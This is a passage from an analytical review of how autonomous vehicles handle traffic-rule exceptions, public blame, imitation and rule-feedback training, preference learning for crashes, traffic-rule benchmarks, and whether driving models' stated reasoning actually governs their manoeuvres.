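*Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations* (Franklin, Awad and Lagnado, 2021) tested whether people accept difficulty as an excuse. Participants judged crashes that followed a driver's mistake in a simple, complex or novel situation. In one novel situation, the driver had to cross the central line illegally to get past a stationary vehicle. In the second of two experiments, with 317 people, blame on a scale up to 100 averaged about 73 for mistakes in simple situations, 61 in novel ones and 47 in complex ones. Participants blamed both humans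 and machines less when the situation was difficult, but they blamed machines more overall, even though they thought the same situations were harder for a machine.

In crash dilemmas, too, participants in *Permissibility, Moral Emotions, and Perceived Moral Agency in Autonomous Driving Dilemmas* (2025) found an AI's decisions less permissible overall than a human driver's.

### Which reasons carry over to a machine

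Some mitigating factors are facts about the situation, such as a blocked lane or an injured passenger, and others are facts about the driver, such as panic. Situational factors generally apply to an AV too, because they do not depend on who is driving. Factors about the driver mostly do not apply, because engineers chose the driving system's characteristics and had time to correct its weaknesses.

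| Factor | When the car chooses | When others judge it afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| A passenger needs a hospital | Can justify a careful violation, if the car can confirm the need | Counts in the car's favour |
| Something blocks the view | Reason to slow down, or to edge out and look | Counts only if the car had slowed down enough |
| Another person's fault | The danger matters, whoever caused it | Shifts some of the blame |
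| Panic | No role | No direct equivalent |
| Fatigue | No role, but faulty sensors are a reason to stop | Does not excuse a failure to stop |
| Inexperience | Reason for caution in an unfamiliar situation | Counts little, and less each time |

Rushing a patient to hospital is the clearest reason people accept for breaking a traffic rule, but a car has trouble confirming that the emergency is real. A robotaxi could offer an emergency button, but passengers who were only running late would soon use it too. Even in a real emergency, the car often has less reason to break the law than it seems. Driving 5 km to a hospital takes six minutes at 50 km/h and five at 60, so speeding up saves only a minute, and the passenger could instead call an ambulance, whose crew can start treatment when they arrive. A sensible design might connect the passenger to a dispatcher, who could authorise particular exceptions,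 such as using a bus lane.

Limited visibility can be a reason for breaking a rule before the act and an excuse for the result afterward. If a parked truck hides the road ahead, the car may have a good reason to move slightly over the line to see past it. If a child then runs out from behind the truck, the car's makers will say that nobody could have seen the child. That is a good excuse only if the car's speed suited how far it could see. Suppose the child appears 10 metres ahead, and the car needs 0.2 seconds to react and brakes at 8 metres per second squared. It stops in about 6 metres from 30 km/h, but needs about 15 from 50 km/h. The planner had information about how far the car could see, so it should have allowed for a child in the hidden area.

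Another person's fault matters mainly for assigning blame afterwards. In emergency scenarios where the vehicle's crossing was legal, participants in Zhang and colleagues' experiments blamed the pedestrian, or whoever else had caused the emergency, more than the vehicle. When an AV's crossing was illegal and ended in a collision, they blamed the AV at least about as much as the other people involved. But another person's fault doesn't give the car more reason to swerve. It should swerve just as readily for someone who fell into the road through no fault of their own as for someone who didn't look.

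Panic, fatigue and inexperience have rough equivalents in software. A planner can run out of computing time, a lens can get dirty, and a scene can be unlike anything in the training data. Designers can foresee these problems and give the car a safe fallback or make it stop. Such excuses do not help human drivers much either. A driver who knows she is tired should not be driving, and in *Nettleship v Weston* (1971) the English Court of Appeal held a learner driver to the standard of a competent one.

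Novelty is the most debatable case, because participants in the study by Franklin and colleagues did blame machines less for mistakes in novel situations. This leniency seems reasonable for a first mistake, but a company can correct its whole fleet after one, whereas a human novice learns only from her own mistakes. An AV operator interviewed for *‘That’s just weird’* (2025), discussing speeding near a school, said that changing the habits of all the drivers in an area might take 40 years, but a software update would reach every vehicle the next day. Inexperience was therefore a poor excuse for the twentieth illegal pass of a school bus in Austin, unless the cause was new or no fix was yet possible.

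An honest mistake about the facts, such as misreading worn road markings, can still partly excuse an AV's makers, at least if a well-designed system would have made the same mistake. But Dutch law could require the owner to pay compensation, since a technical defect is not force majeure.

A planner can use only the middle column of the table. Software can also use the layered exceptions in *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* after a violation, to check whether an exception justified it. Similarly, a planner has only some of the information that the Agent-Deed-Consequence model uses. It can determine whether an act would break a rule and estimate the likely consequences, and it may have information about why its passenger is in a hurry. It cannot have the actual outcome in advance, which strongly affects how people judge the act.

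### Whether public judgment should set the standard

AVs use roads that belong to everyone, and many of the people they endanger or delay never agreed to ride in one, which is a good argument for giving the public a say. The law already does so to some extent, because jurors often decide what a reasonable driver would have done. There is also a practical reason to take public opinion seriously. Zhang and colleagues found that participants were less willing to use an AV after reading about AVs that crossed a line illegally and had a collision, though near misses made no significant difference.

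Blame is nevertheless a bad guide for a planner. Participants gave the same crossing very different ratings depending on whether someone happened to reverse out of a driveway. Philosophers use the term moral luck for cases where people judge an act partly by results the person acting did not control. Pflanzer and colleagues recognise this as a limitation of their experiment and say that people should judge an AV by the foreseeable consequences of its actions. A company that tuned its cars to minimise blame would have no consistent target, since people blamed AVs more than humans both for crossing the line and for staying behind it. The experiments also cannot show whether the higher blame for machines is a prejudice or a reasonable demand on companies, which have more time to prepare than a driver does.

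The participants were not representative of the public either. They were mostly ethicists, philosophers, students and British users of an online survey site, judging from outside the vehicle. None of the studies recruited people as cyclists or ambulance crews, who have the most at stake in some of these scenarios. A majority can also be wrong about a minority's safety. Passing a loading school bus would be unacceptable even if every driver surveyed on East Oltorf Street approved of it.

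Public judgment is more useful for finding reasons than for weighing them. The Delft experts noticed that a car waiting behind a cyclist can itself cause stress, which a designer working from the traffic code might miss. To learn which reasons people accept, researchers could describe a manoeuvre and its risks without revealing the outcome, and vary only the reason and the type of driver. If most people, including most cyclists, accepted 72 seconds of delay as a reason to cross a solid line when the car can see 200 metres of empty road, that would be evidence for changing the rule, but it would not entitle a company to change the rule on its own. The British exception for slow cyclists shows how a legislature can change such a rule. The exception specifies the reason, sets a limit of 10 mph, and applies equally to human drivers and machines.

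## Training a driving model to respect norms

British road rules explicitly allow drivers to cross a solid line to pass a slow cyclist, but many other driving norms exist only in drivers' behaviour. No statute specifies how long to wait before passing a delivery van, or how far to creep forward at a crowded junction to show that one means to go. Some engineers therefore think a car should learn norms from examples. Their case is good for courtesies and small everyday judgements, but weak for rare situations and for norms that drivers often break. Researchers who train models to respect norms also end up writing rules, because they need a standard for rewarding or grading the model. Prakken predicted this when he listed training among his three routes to compliance.

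### How a network learns to drive

Imitation learning trains a neural network on recordings of driving. Each recording pairs what the cameras captured with what the driver did. The training software adjusts the network to reduce the average gap between its output and the driver's action:

$$L = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \lVert \hat a_t - a_t^* \rVert^2$$

Here $a_t^*$ is the steering and throttle the driver chose at moment $t$, $\hat a_t$ is the network's choice, and $T$ is the number of moments. No term in the formula represents a norm, so the network learns to stop at red lights only because the drivers in the data stopped.

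In reinforcement learning, the network tries actions, usually in simulation, and a reward function scores them. Training then makes the high-scoring actions more likely. Engineers can put norms into the reward function much as they put them into a planner's cost function. However, a planner calculates its cost function while driving, whereas the reward function is used only during training.

A vision-language-action (VLA) model takes in camera images and text and outputs driving actions, often along with written reasoning. Developers usually start from a model trained on vast amounts of text and pictures, so it can recognise a school bus or a traffic cone before it is trained on any driving data. They then train it to drive by imitation, and sometimes also by reinforcement learning.

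According to Teslarati, Tesla vice-president Ashok Elluswamy argues that a network trained on recordings of people's driving also learns their values. He contrasts Tesla's single network with systems that separate perception, prediction and planning. As an example, he describes a car that could avoid a puddle by briefly entering an empty oncoming lane, and he calls such choices "mini-trolley problems".

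A rule for handling puddles would be hard to write because the right choice depends on how deep the water looks, whether a pedestrian would get splashed, how far ahead the road is visible and how fast the car is going. Thousands of drivers have already made this choice, and data on what they did reflect all of these features, although nobody listed them. The same data include drivers who waited behind a delivery van, checked the oncoming lane and went round. A model trained to imitate these drivers can therefore learn how much weight a norm carries in a particular scene, which designers of cost functions and rulebooks struggle to specify by hand.

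The approach also works outside the laboratory. In *Learning to Drive from a World Model*, Goff, Hogan and colleagues (2025) trained a network on real driving without engineered driving rules, and it now steers cars in a driver-assistance system. A well-known weakness of plain imitation is that a small error can take the car to a position that no human driver in the data was ever in, so the network has no example of how to recover. Goff and colleagues therefore let the network practise in a simulator built from real drives. One version of the simulator shifts the recorded images to a new viewpoint, and another uses a second network to generate what the camera would show next.

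### Bad habits, hidden reasons and rare events

A network trained to copy human drivers also copies their violations. On East Oltorf Street in Austin, five human drivers passed a school bus that was loading children, and passing would look normal in recordings from that street. The formula above can also produce behaviour that nobody chose, because the output that minimises a squared error is the average. If 70% of drivers roll through a stop sign at 3 metres per second and 30% stop, the network with the lowest error rolls through at 2.1 metres per second. Many newer networks avoid this by predicting several possible actions with a probability for each, but the choice between rolling and stopping still depends on how common each one is.

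A company can filter its data to keep only careful drivers, but someone then has to define "careful", which still means writing down a norm. A filter that removes every illegal manoeuvre also removes the justified ones, such as crossing a solid line to make way for an ambulance, and these exceptions were a main reason to learn from people. Gibea and Uszkai raise the related objection that copying drivers lacks an ethical framework to guide the engineers who do it, even though they describe good everyday driving as a kind of practical wisdom that people acquire through experience.

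The recordings also leave out many of the drivers' reasons. In footage from a bonnet camera, a parent speeding to hospital with a sick child looks the same as a driver who is late for a film. A network trained on both learns that people sometimes speed on that road, but it cannot learn that only the parent had a justification.

Rare situations have little effect on a network's average accuracy, so training does little to correct mistakes in them. If 50 of a company's 10 million short clips show a police traffic break, a network that handles all 50 wrongly loses only 0.0005% of its accuracy. Developers can show the network these clips more often or simulate new ones, but only for situations they have thought of, and written rules have the same limit. General knowledge may help a VLA model, which could infer that a freeway is closed from the police cars stopped across it. Tests of such models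 on traffic rules suggest that developers can't rely on this yet.

### Feedback from three Highway Code rules

One remedy is to combine imitation with written rules. Dagda, Asodia and colleagues did this with a small VLA model in *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine-Tuning Vision–Language–Action Models with Symbolic Traffic Rules* (November 2026). The model takes in one front-camera image, the car's speed and similar readings as text, and a navigation instruction. It outputs a throttle value, a steering value and an explanation.

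The team first trained it by imitation on about 20,000 images from CARLA, a driving simulator. The demonstrator was a program that followed a route and reacted to red lights and obstacles ahead, so the data contained no human courtesies or exceptions. The team then encoded parts of the UK Highway Code as three checks:

- **Safe speed:** the software sets a speed threshold for the road layout, nearby road users, the weather and visibility, and the car must stay below the lowest of these.
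- **Following distance:** the car must keep its normal stopping distance times the largest of four factors, for traffic, visibility, road surface and type of vehicle.
- **Priority for vulnerable road users:** the car must start to slow for people crossing, or waiting to cross, a road it is turning into or out of. It must do the same for people at zebra and similar crossings, and for pedestrians at a light-controlled crossing when its own light is red.

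The thresholds are the team's own interpretation of the Code. A second vision-language model, which stayed unchanged during training, judged each scene by labelling the image with facts such as "the road is wet" or "a pedestrian is crossing". A logic program used these facts to determine which rules applied. For each image, the driving model proposed four slightly different actions. The software calculated where each would take the car a moment later, checked the result against the rules, and gave the action this reward:

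$$R = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{r} s_r + 0.05\,\frac{k}{n} - \lVert a - a^* \rVert^2$$

Here $n$ is the number of rules that apply and $k$ is the number the action keeps. Each $s_r$ is 1 for a rule kept and −1 for a rule broken, and the last term penalises departing from the demonstrator's action $a^*$. Suppose only the rule about pedestrians applies, and the demonstrator drove on with the throttle at 0.5. Copying the demonstrator scores −1. Releasing the throttle completely scores 1 + 0.05 − 0.25 = 0.8 if that is enough to slow the car, so training moves the model towards slowing down.

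On about 3,600 test images, the share of checks passed rose from 92.9% after imitation to 97.6% with the best of three training methods. The scores for each rule, on a scale from −1 (always broken) to 1 (always kept), changed by very different amounts:

| Rule | After imitation | After rule feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Safe speed | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| Following distance | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Priority for vulnerable road users | −1.00 | 1.00 |

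The imitation-only model never slowed for a pedestrian when it should have, but it still passed 92.9% of the checks because such scenes were a small part of the test. On icy roads, it kept to a safe speed only 43.6% of the time because the demonstrator had often driven too fast for ice. Rule feedback completely corrected both faults. This is good evidence that a written rule can teach a norm missing from the demonstrations.

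It is less clear how much of the improvement came from the rules. The second stage of training also rewarded copying the demonstrator, and the average throttle error fell from 47% to 19%, so the model had evidently not learned to copy very well in the first stage. Dagda and colleagues did not test a second stage that rewarded copying alone. They retrained the model with one rule at a time left out of the reward, and concluded that each rule mainly teaches the behaviour it covers. Their figures support this for following distance, where violations rose from 5.9% to 8.0% without the rule, but not for pedestrians. Pedestrian violations rose from zero to 6.1% without the pedestrian rule, but also to 5.4% without the speed rule and 4.4% without the distance rule, even though the reward still included the pedestrian rule in both cases.

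The test also used the same vision-language model as the training to judge the scenes, so if that model fails to detect a pedestrian, the rule does not apply and the car's failure to slow goes uncounted. The test was offline too. The driving model predicted its next five steps from recorded data, so no other road user could react to them.

The pass rate does not measure whether the model can handle justified exceptions. Each check has only three results (kept, broken or not applicable), so an action that breaks a rule for a good reason counts as a failure. For example, a car would fail the speed check if it accelerated past the threshold to escape a truck running a red light, but pass if it stayed below the threshold and was hit. All three rules also favour going slower. On straight roads, the best-scoring version braked in 38.7% of cases, compared with about 30% for the other two, and accelerated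 in only 4%, compared with about 10%. Some of this may be sensible caution, but the Google car that held up traffic at 24 mph would also have done well on these checks, because none of them penalises needless slowness.

To test whether a driving model handles exceptions to rules, someone would first have to decide in which scenes breaking a rule is right. Researchers would then have to count it as a failure if the car followed the rule in those scenes.

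### Learning from two people's preferences

Researchers can ask people which of two manoeuvres is better and train a model on the answers, instead of writing rules. This method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is common in training chatbots. In August 2026, *The Ethical Decision Head* (Mbrice, Ali and colleagues) applied it to crashes. Their software takes over from the ordinary driving system when braking cannot prevent a collision, and stays on course, swerves left or swerves right. Its input is 40 numbers instead of camera images. These include the car's speed, how many passengers it carries and how many pedestrians are in each possible path.

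Human raters looked at pairs of manoeuvres and picked the more ethical one. From these choices, a network called the reward model learned to give each manoeuvre a score $\hat R$ such that

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\hat R(A)-\hat R(B))}}$$

If one manoeuvre scores one point more than another, the model predicts that a rater will prefer the higher-scoring one 73% of the time. A second network then learned to choose manoeuvres that score well. Its reward was 70% learned score and 30% fixed safety score.

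Mbrice and colleagues wrote 200 collision scenarios, 160 for training and 40 for testing. A codebook defined the "utilitarian" answer to each as the manoeuvre that hit the fewest pedestrians. With human feedback, the network gave this answer in 42.5% of the test scenarios. When the team removed the human feedback and used only the fixed reward, accuracy reached 90.3%. They also trained a "Kantian" version, but its correct answer was always to stay on course, so a network could get every scenario right by doing that and ignoring the details. They present this version only as a check that the training software worked.

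The team says the score was low because the raters rewarded self-sacrifice and disliked actively redirecting harm, and the network faithfully learned these preferences. The results fit this explanation poorly. The network trained on feedback did swerve right but never left, although left was the correct answer in half of the 200 scenarios. A preference for self-sacrifice or inaction would hardly distinguish left from right. The codebook also counted only pedestrians, so sacrificing the car's passengers to save pedestrians should often have matched its answer. It is more likely that the reward model learned noise. The training curves support this, because the learned reward levelled off while the true result kept getting worse.

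The preferences came from just two people, whom the team recruited from a college population because they had no training in ethical theory. Mbrice and colleagues acknowledge that their findings apply only to this pair. Adding raters would reduce the noise but would not settle whose preferences should count. The trained network always picks the manoeuvre it rates highest. If 55% of raters think passing a cyclist closely is fine and 45% object, a car trained this way could pass closely every time. The objectors, who may include most of the cyclists, would then have no influence on its driving.

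Preferences about ordinary driving would be more useful than preferences about crashes. Veljko Dubljević, who helped develop the Agent-Deed-Consequence model, points out that accidents often come from low-stakes decisions, such as driving five miles an hour over the limit or rolling through a stop sign (NC State, 2025). He wants to train AVs on people's judgments of such cases. These judgments depend partly on how a manoeuvre turns out, so a reward model trained on them would learn to reward good luck unless researchers hid the outcome from the raters.

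### Five levels of traffic rules

Ma and colleagues tested in March 2026 how well general AI models reason about traffic rules. Their benchmark, DriveCombo, has about 70,000 multiple-choice questions. Each question shows four frames from a simulated scene, describes the situation and offers four possible actions. An earlier benchmark, *Passing the Driving Knowledge Test* (2025), had already found models' knowledge of traffic rules limited, but it asked about one rule at a time. DriveCombo combines rules at five levels of difficulty. This table gives the percentage of correct answers:

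| Level | GPT-5 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Qwen3-VL 8B | Qwen3-VL 8B, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A single rule | 86.9 | 83.8 | 72.5 | 90.3 |
| 2. Several fixed rules, such as signs and speed limits | 83.7 | 82.2 | 66.6 | 89.8 |
| 3. Rules about moving road users | 72.1 | 71.0 | 63.8 | 83.7 |
| 4. Fixed rules and moving road users together | 69.8 | 69.6 | 55.4 | 78.7 |
| 5. Rules that conflict | 44.2 | 44.0 | 35.0 | 60.2 |

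Guessing would give 25%. The sharp drop at the last level appeared in all 14 models tested, which date from 2025. Difficulty reading the images was not the main cause, because when Ma and colleagues replaced them with written descriptions, GPT-5 Pro's score on conflicting rules rose only to 47.4%.

Fine-tuning, which is further training on example questions, helped much more. The model in the last column could also look up passages from the rule books and was told to reason step by step, but without fine-tuning, these two aids brought its score on conflicts only to 40.9%. The training questions came from the same process as the test questions, so the model may have learned the benchmark's fixed order of priorities more than a general ability to resolve conflicts.

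Ma and colleagues' definition of a conflict leaves out most justified exceptions. Two rules conflict if one requires an action the other forbids, or if their speed ranges do not overlap. A ban and a permission do not count as a conflict, yet exceptions in traffic law are usually permissions, such as the Queensland rule that allows overtaking when the view is clear. The order of priorities also puts "emergency exceptions" last, below road markings. Taken literally, this means a driver would be wrong to cross a solid line to get an injured passenger to hospital.

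Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the questions, and a question was accepted only if Claude, GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro all judged its answer valid. The same three models then got fewer than half of the conflict questions right. These results are compatible because approving a proposed answer is easier than choosing it over three plausible alternatives. They suggest that a model can recognise which norm should prevail when someone points it out, but still fail to apply it unprompted.

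Answering questions is also different from driving. Ma and colleagues turned some of their scenes into fifteen short simulated routes and ran two older trained planners on them. The planners' driving scores were 27.6 and 26.7, down from 45.8 and 42.4 on an existing set of routes. In another test, fine-tuning a model on DriveCombo reduced the average distance between its planned path and a human driver's from 3.24 to 2.68 metres. The model got better at imitating human drivers, but this doesn't show that it got better at following rules, since a path can be close to a human's and still break a rule, or be far from it and lawful.

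### Commonsense driving tests

A human learner takes a short driving test, and the examiner assumes that common sense will cover whatever the test leaves out. In 2021, De Freitas, Censi and colleagues argued in *From driverless dilemmas to more practical commonsense tests for automated vehicles* that testers should not assume the same of AVs. They proposed testing common sense directly, as part of testing whether a car follows the rules of the road. Two of them, Andrea Censi and Emilio Frazzoli, had also helped develop rulebooks.

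Like trolley problems, the researchers' tests would use carefully chosen situations to reveal a driver's priorities. The situations would be realistic ones instead of unavoidable deaths, such as an obstacle that a car can pass only by bending a rule. A good AV should be safe, predictable, reasonable, uniform, comfortable and explainable. "Uniform" means treating similar situations alike, and "reasonable" means not offending people's sense of logic or justice. The researchers expect a ranking of better and worse responses more often than a single right answer, and they want the car to know when to break a rule and by how much.

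So far the idea has led mainly to more proposals. In Fortune (2024), Henry Liu of the University of Michigan suggested a driver's test for AVs that would check whether a car can turn left across traffic without a green arrow, halt at a stop sign, and yield to a small pedestrian. These are sensible minimum requirements, but they test basic competence and include no situation in which a rule should give way. Virginia Tech's *Researchers work to create the ultimate driver’s test for automated vehicles* (2026) comes closer, describing a standard "curriculum" that includes uncommon scenarios and compares AVs with human drivers in the same situations. Guo, one of the researchers, warns that early safety data may make AVs look safer than they are because companies choose easy places to start. Benchmarks such as ScenicRules, which scores simulated driving against ranked rules, supply some of the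 tools for such a test.

Britain has come closest to making good judgment a legal requirement. But the UK government's draft safety principles are general standards, so an assessor would still need test scenarios to apply them.

A commonsense test could use pairs of scenes that differ in one relevant feature. In one pair, a car waits behind a delivery van, and the oncoming lane is either empty or disappears round a blind bend. In another pair, an ambulance comes up behind the car on a road with a solid line, with its siren either on or off. A car that always obeys the line or always crosses it gets only half of the siren scenes right, because the correct behaviour depends on the siren. Other pairs should differ in something irrelevant, such as the colour of the van, and the car should then behave the same way in both scenes.

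Such a test would need many variations, partly because companies could train their models on any scenes they knew in advance. To show with 95% confidence that a car fails in fewer than 1 in 100 encounters of a given type, a tester needs about 300 trials without a failure, since $0.99^{300} \approx 0.05$. That failure rate would still be far too high for encounters with school buses that are loading children. Showing a rate below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials without a failure, which is practical only in simulation.

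### Whether stated reasons explain the driving

VLA models seem to have an advantage over other trained networks because they can generate a reason in words for each manoeuvre. If a car crosses a solid line and its log reads "the van is unloading and the oncoming lane is clear", this looks like the justification a court would want, but it is useful only if that reason actually led to the manoeuvre.

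In *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) surveyed 171 papers on reasoning in driving models. They consider whether a model's stated reasoning determines how it drives to be the field's most important question. They warn that a model may produce a convincing explanation that its planner ignores, or drive safely for reasons other than the stated ones. They ran no experiments, but the design of some models shows how this could happen.

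In Dagda and colleagues' model, one part of the network calculates the throttle and steering from an internal summary of the scene, and a separate part generates the explanation, so the action does not depend on the explanation. Software assembled the training explanations from sensor readings and scene labels, so they did not record a driver's reasons. The rule feedback that followed rewarded only actions. After this training, the model slowed for pedestrians in every test scene, but the team did not report whether its explanations changed accordingly.

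Results from other models are harder to interpret. Tang and colleagues cite AutoDrive-R², which learned to write out its reasoning and then correct it. Its planned paths were on average 0.19 metres from a human driver's, compared with 1.45 metres for the model it was built on. Training with reasoning evidently helped, but the trained model may not depend on the written reasoning while driving. OneVL replaced written reasoning with six internal vectors. It scored 88.8 on a planning test, slightly better than the 88.3 of a version that wrote its reasoning out, and took 4.5 seconds instead of 6.6. Good planning apparently didn't require written reasoning. Even 4.5 seconds would be too slow for a busy street, since a car at 50 km/h travels about 62 metres in that time.

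Tang and colleagues propose testing such models by changing the stated reasoning and checking whether the action changes with it. Changing "the van is unloading" to "the van is waiting at a red light" should make the car stay behind the van, while changing "white van" to "blue van" should make no difference. The altered text must still describe a plausible situation, because a model may react unpredictably to nonsense. Researchers should look for a change in the manoeuvre, such as waiting instead of passing, rather than an exact shift in the path.

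A reason can also be false, for example if hazard lights are logged but don't appear in the video. Investigators can check this after a crash by comparing the log with the recordings. A car may also act on a reason that is true but insufficient, for example if it crosses a line to save its passenger ten seconds. An intervention test would only confirm that this was the car's reason, and people would still have to judge whether it was good enough.

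Ford's planner has an advantage here because its log of rejected options comes from the same procedure that chose the manoeuvre. A trained model could get some of the same benefit if it proposed several trajectories and a separate program checked them against written rules. The program's record would show why it rejected a trajectory, though not why the model proposed it.
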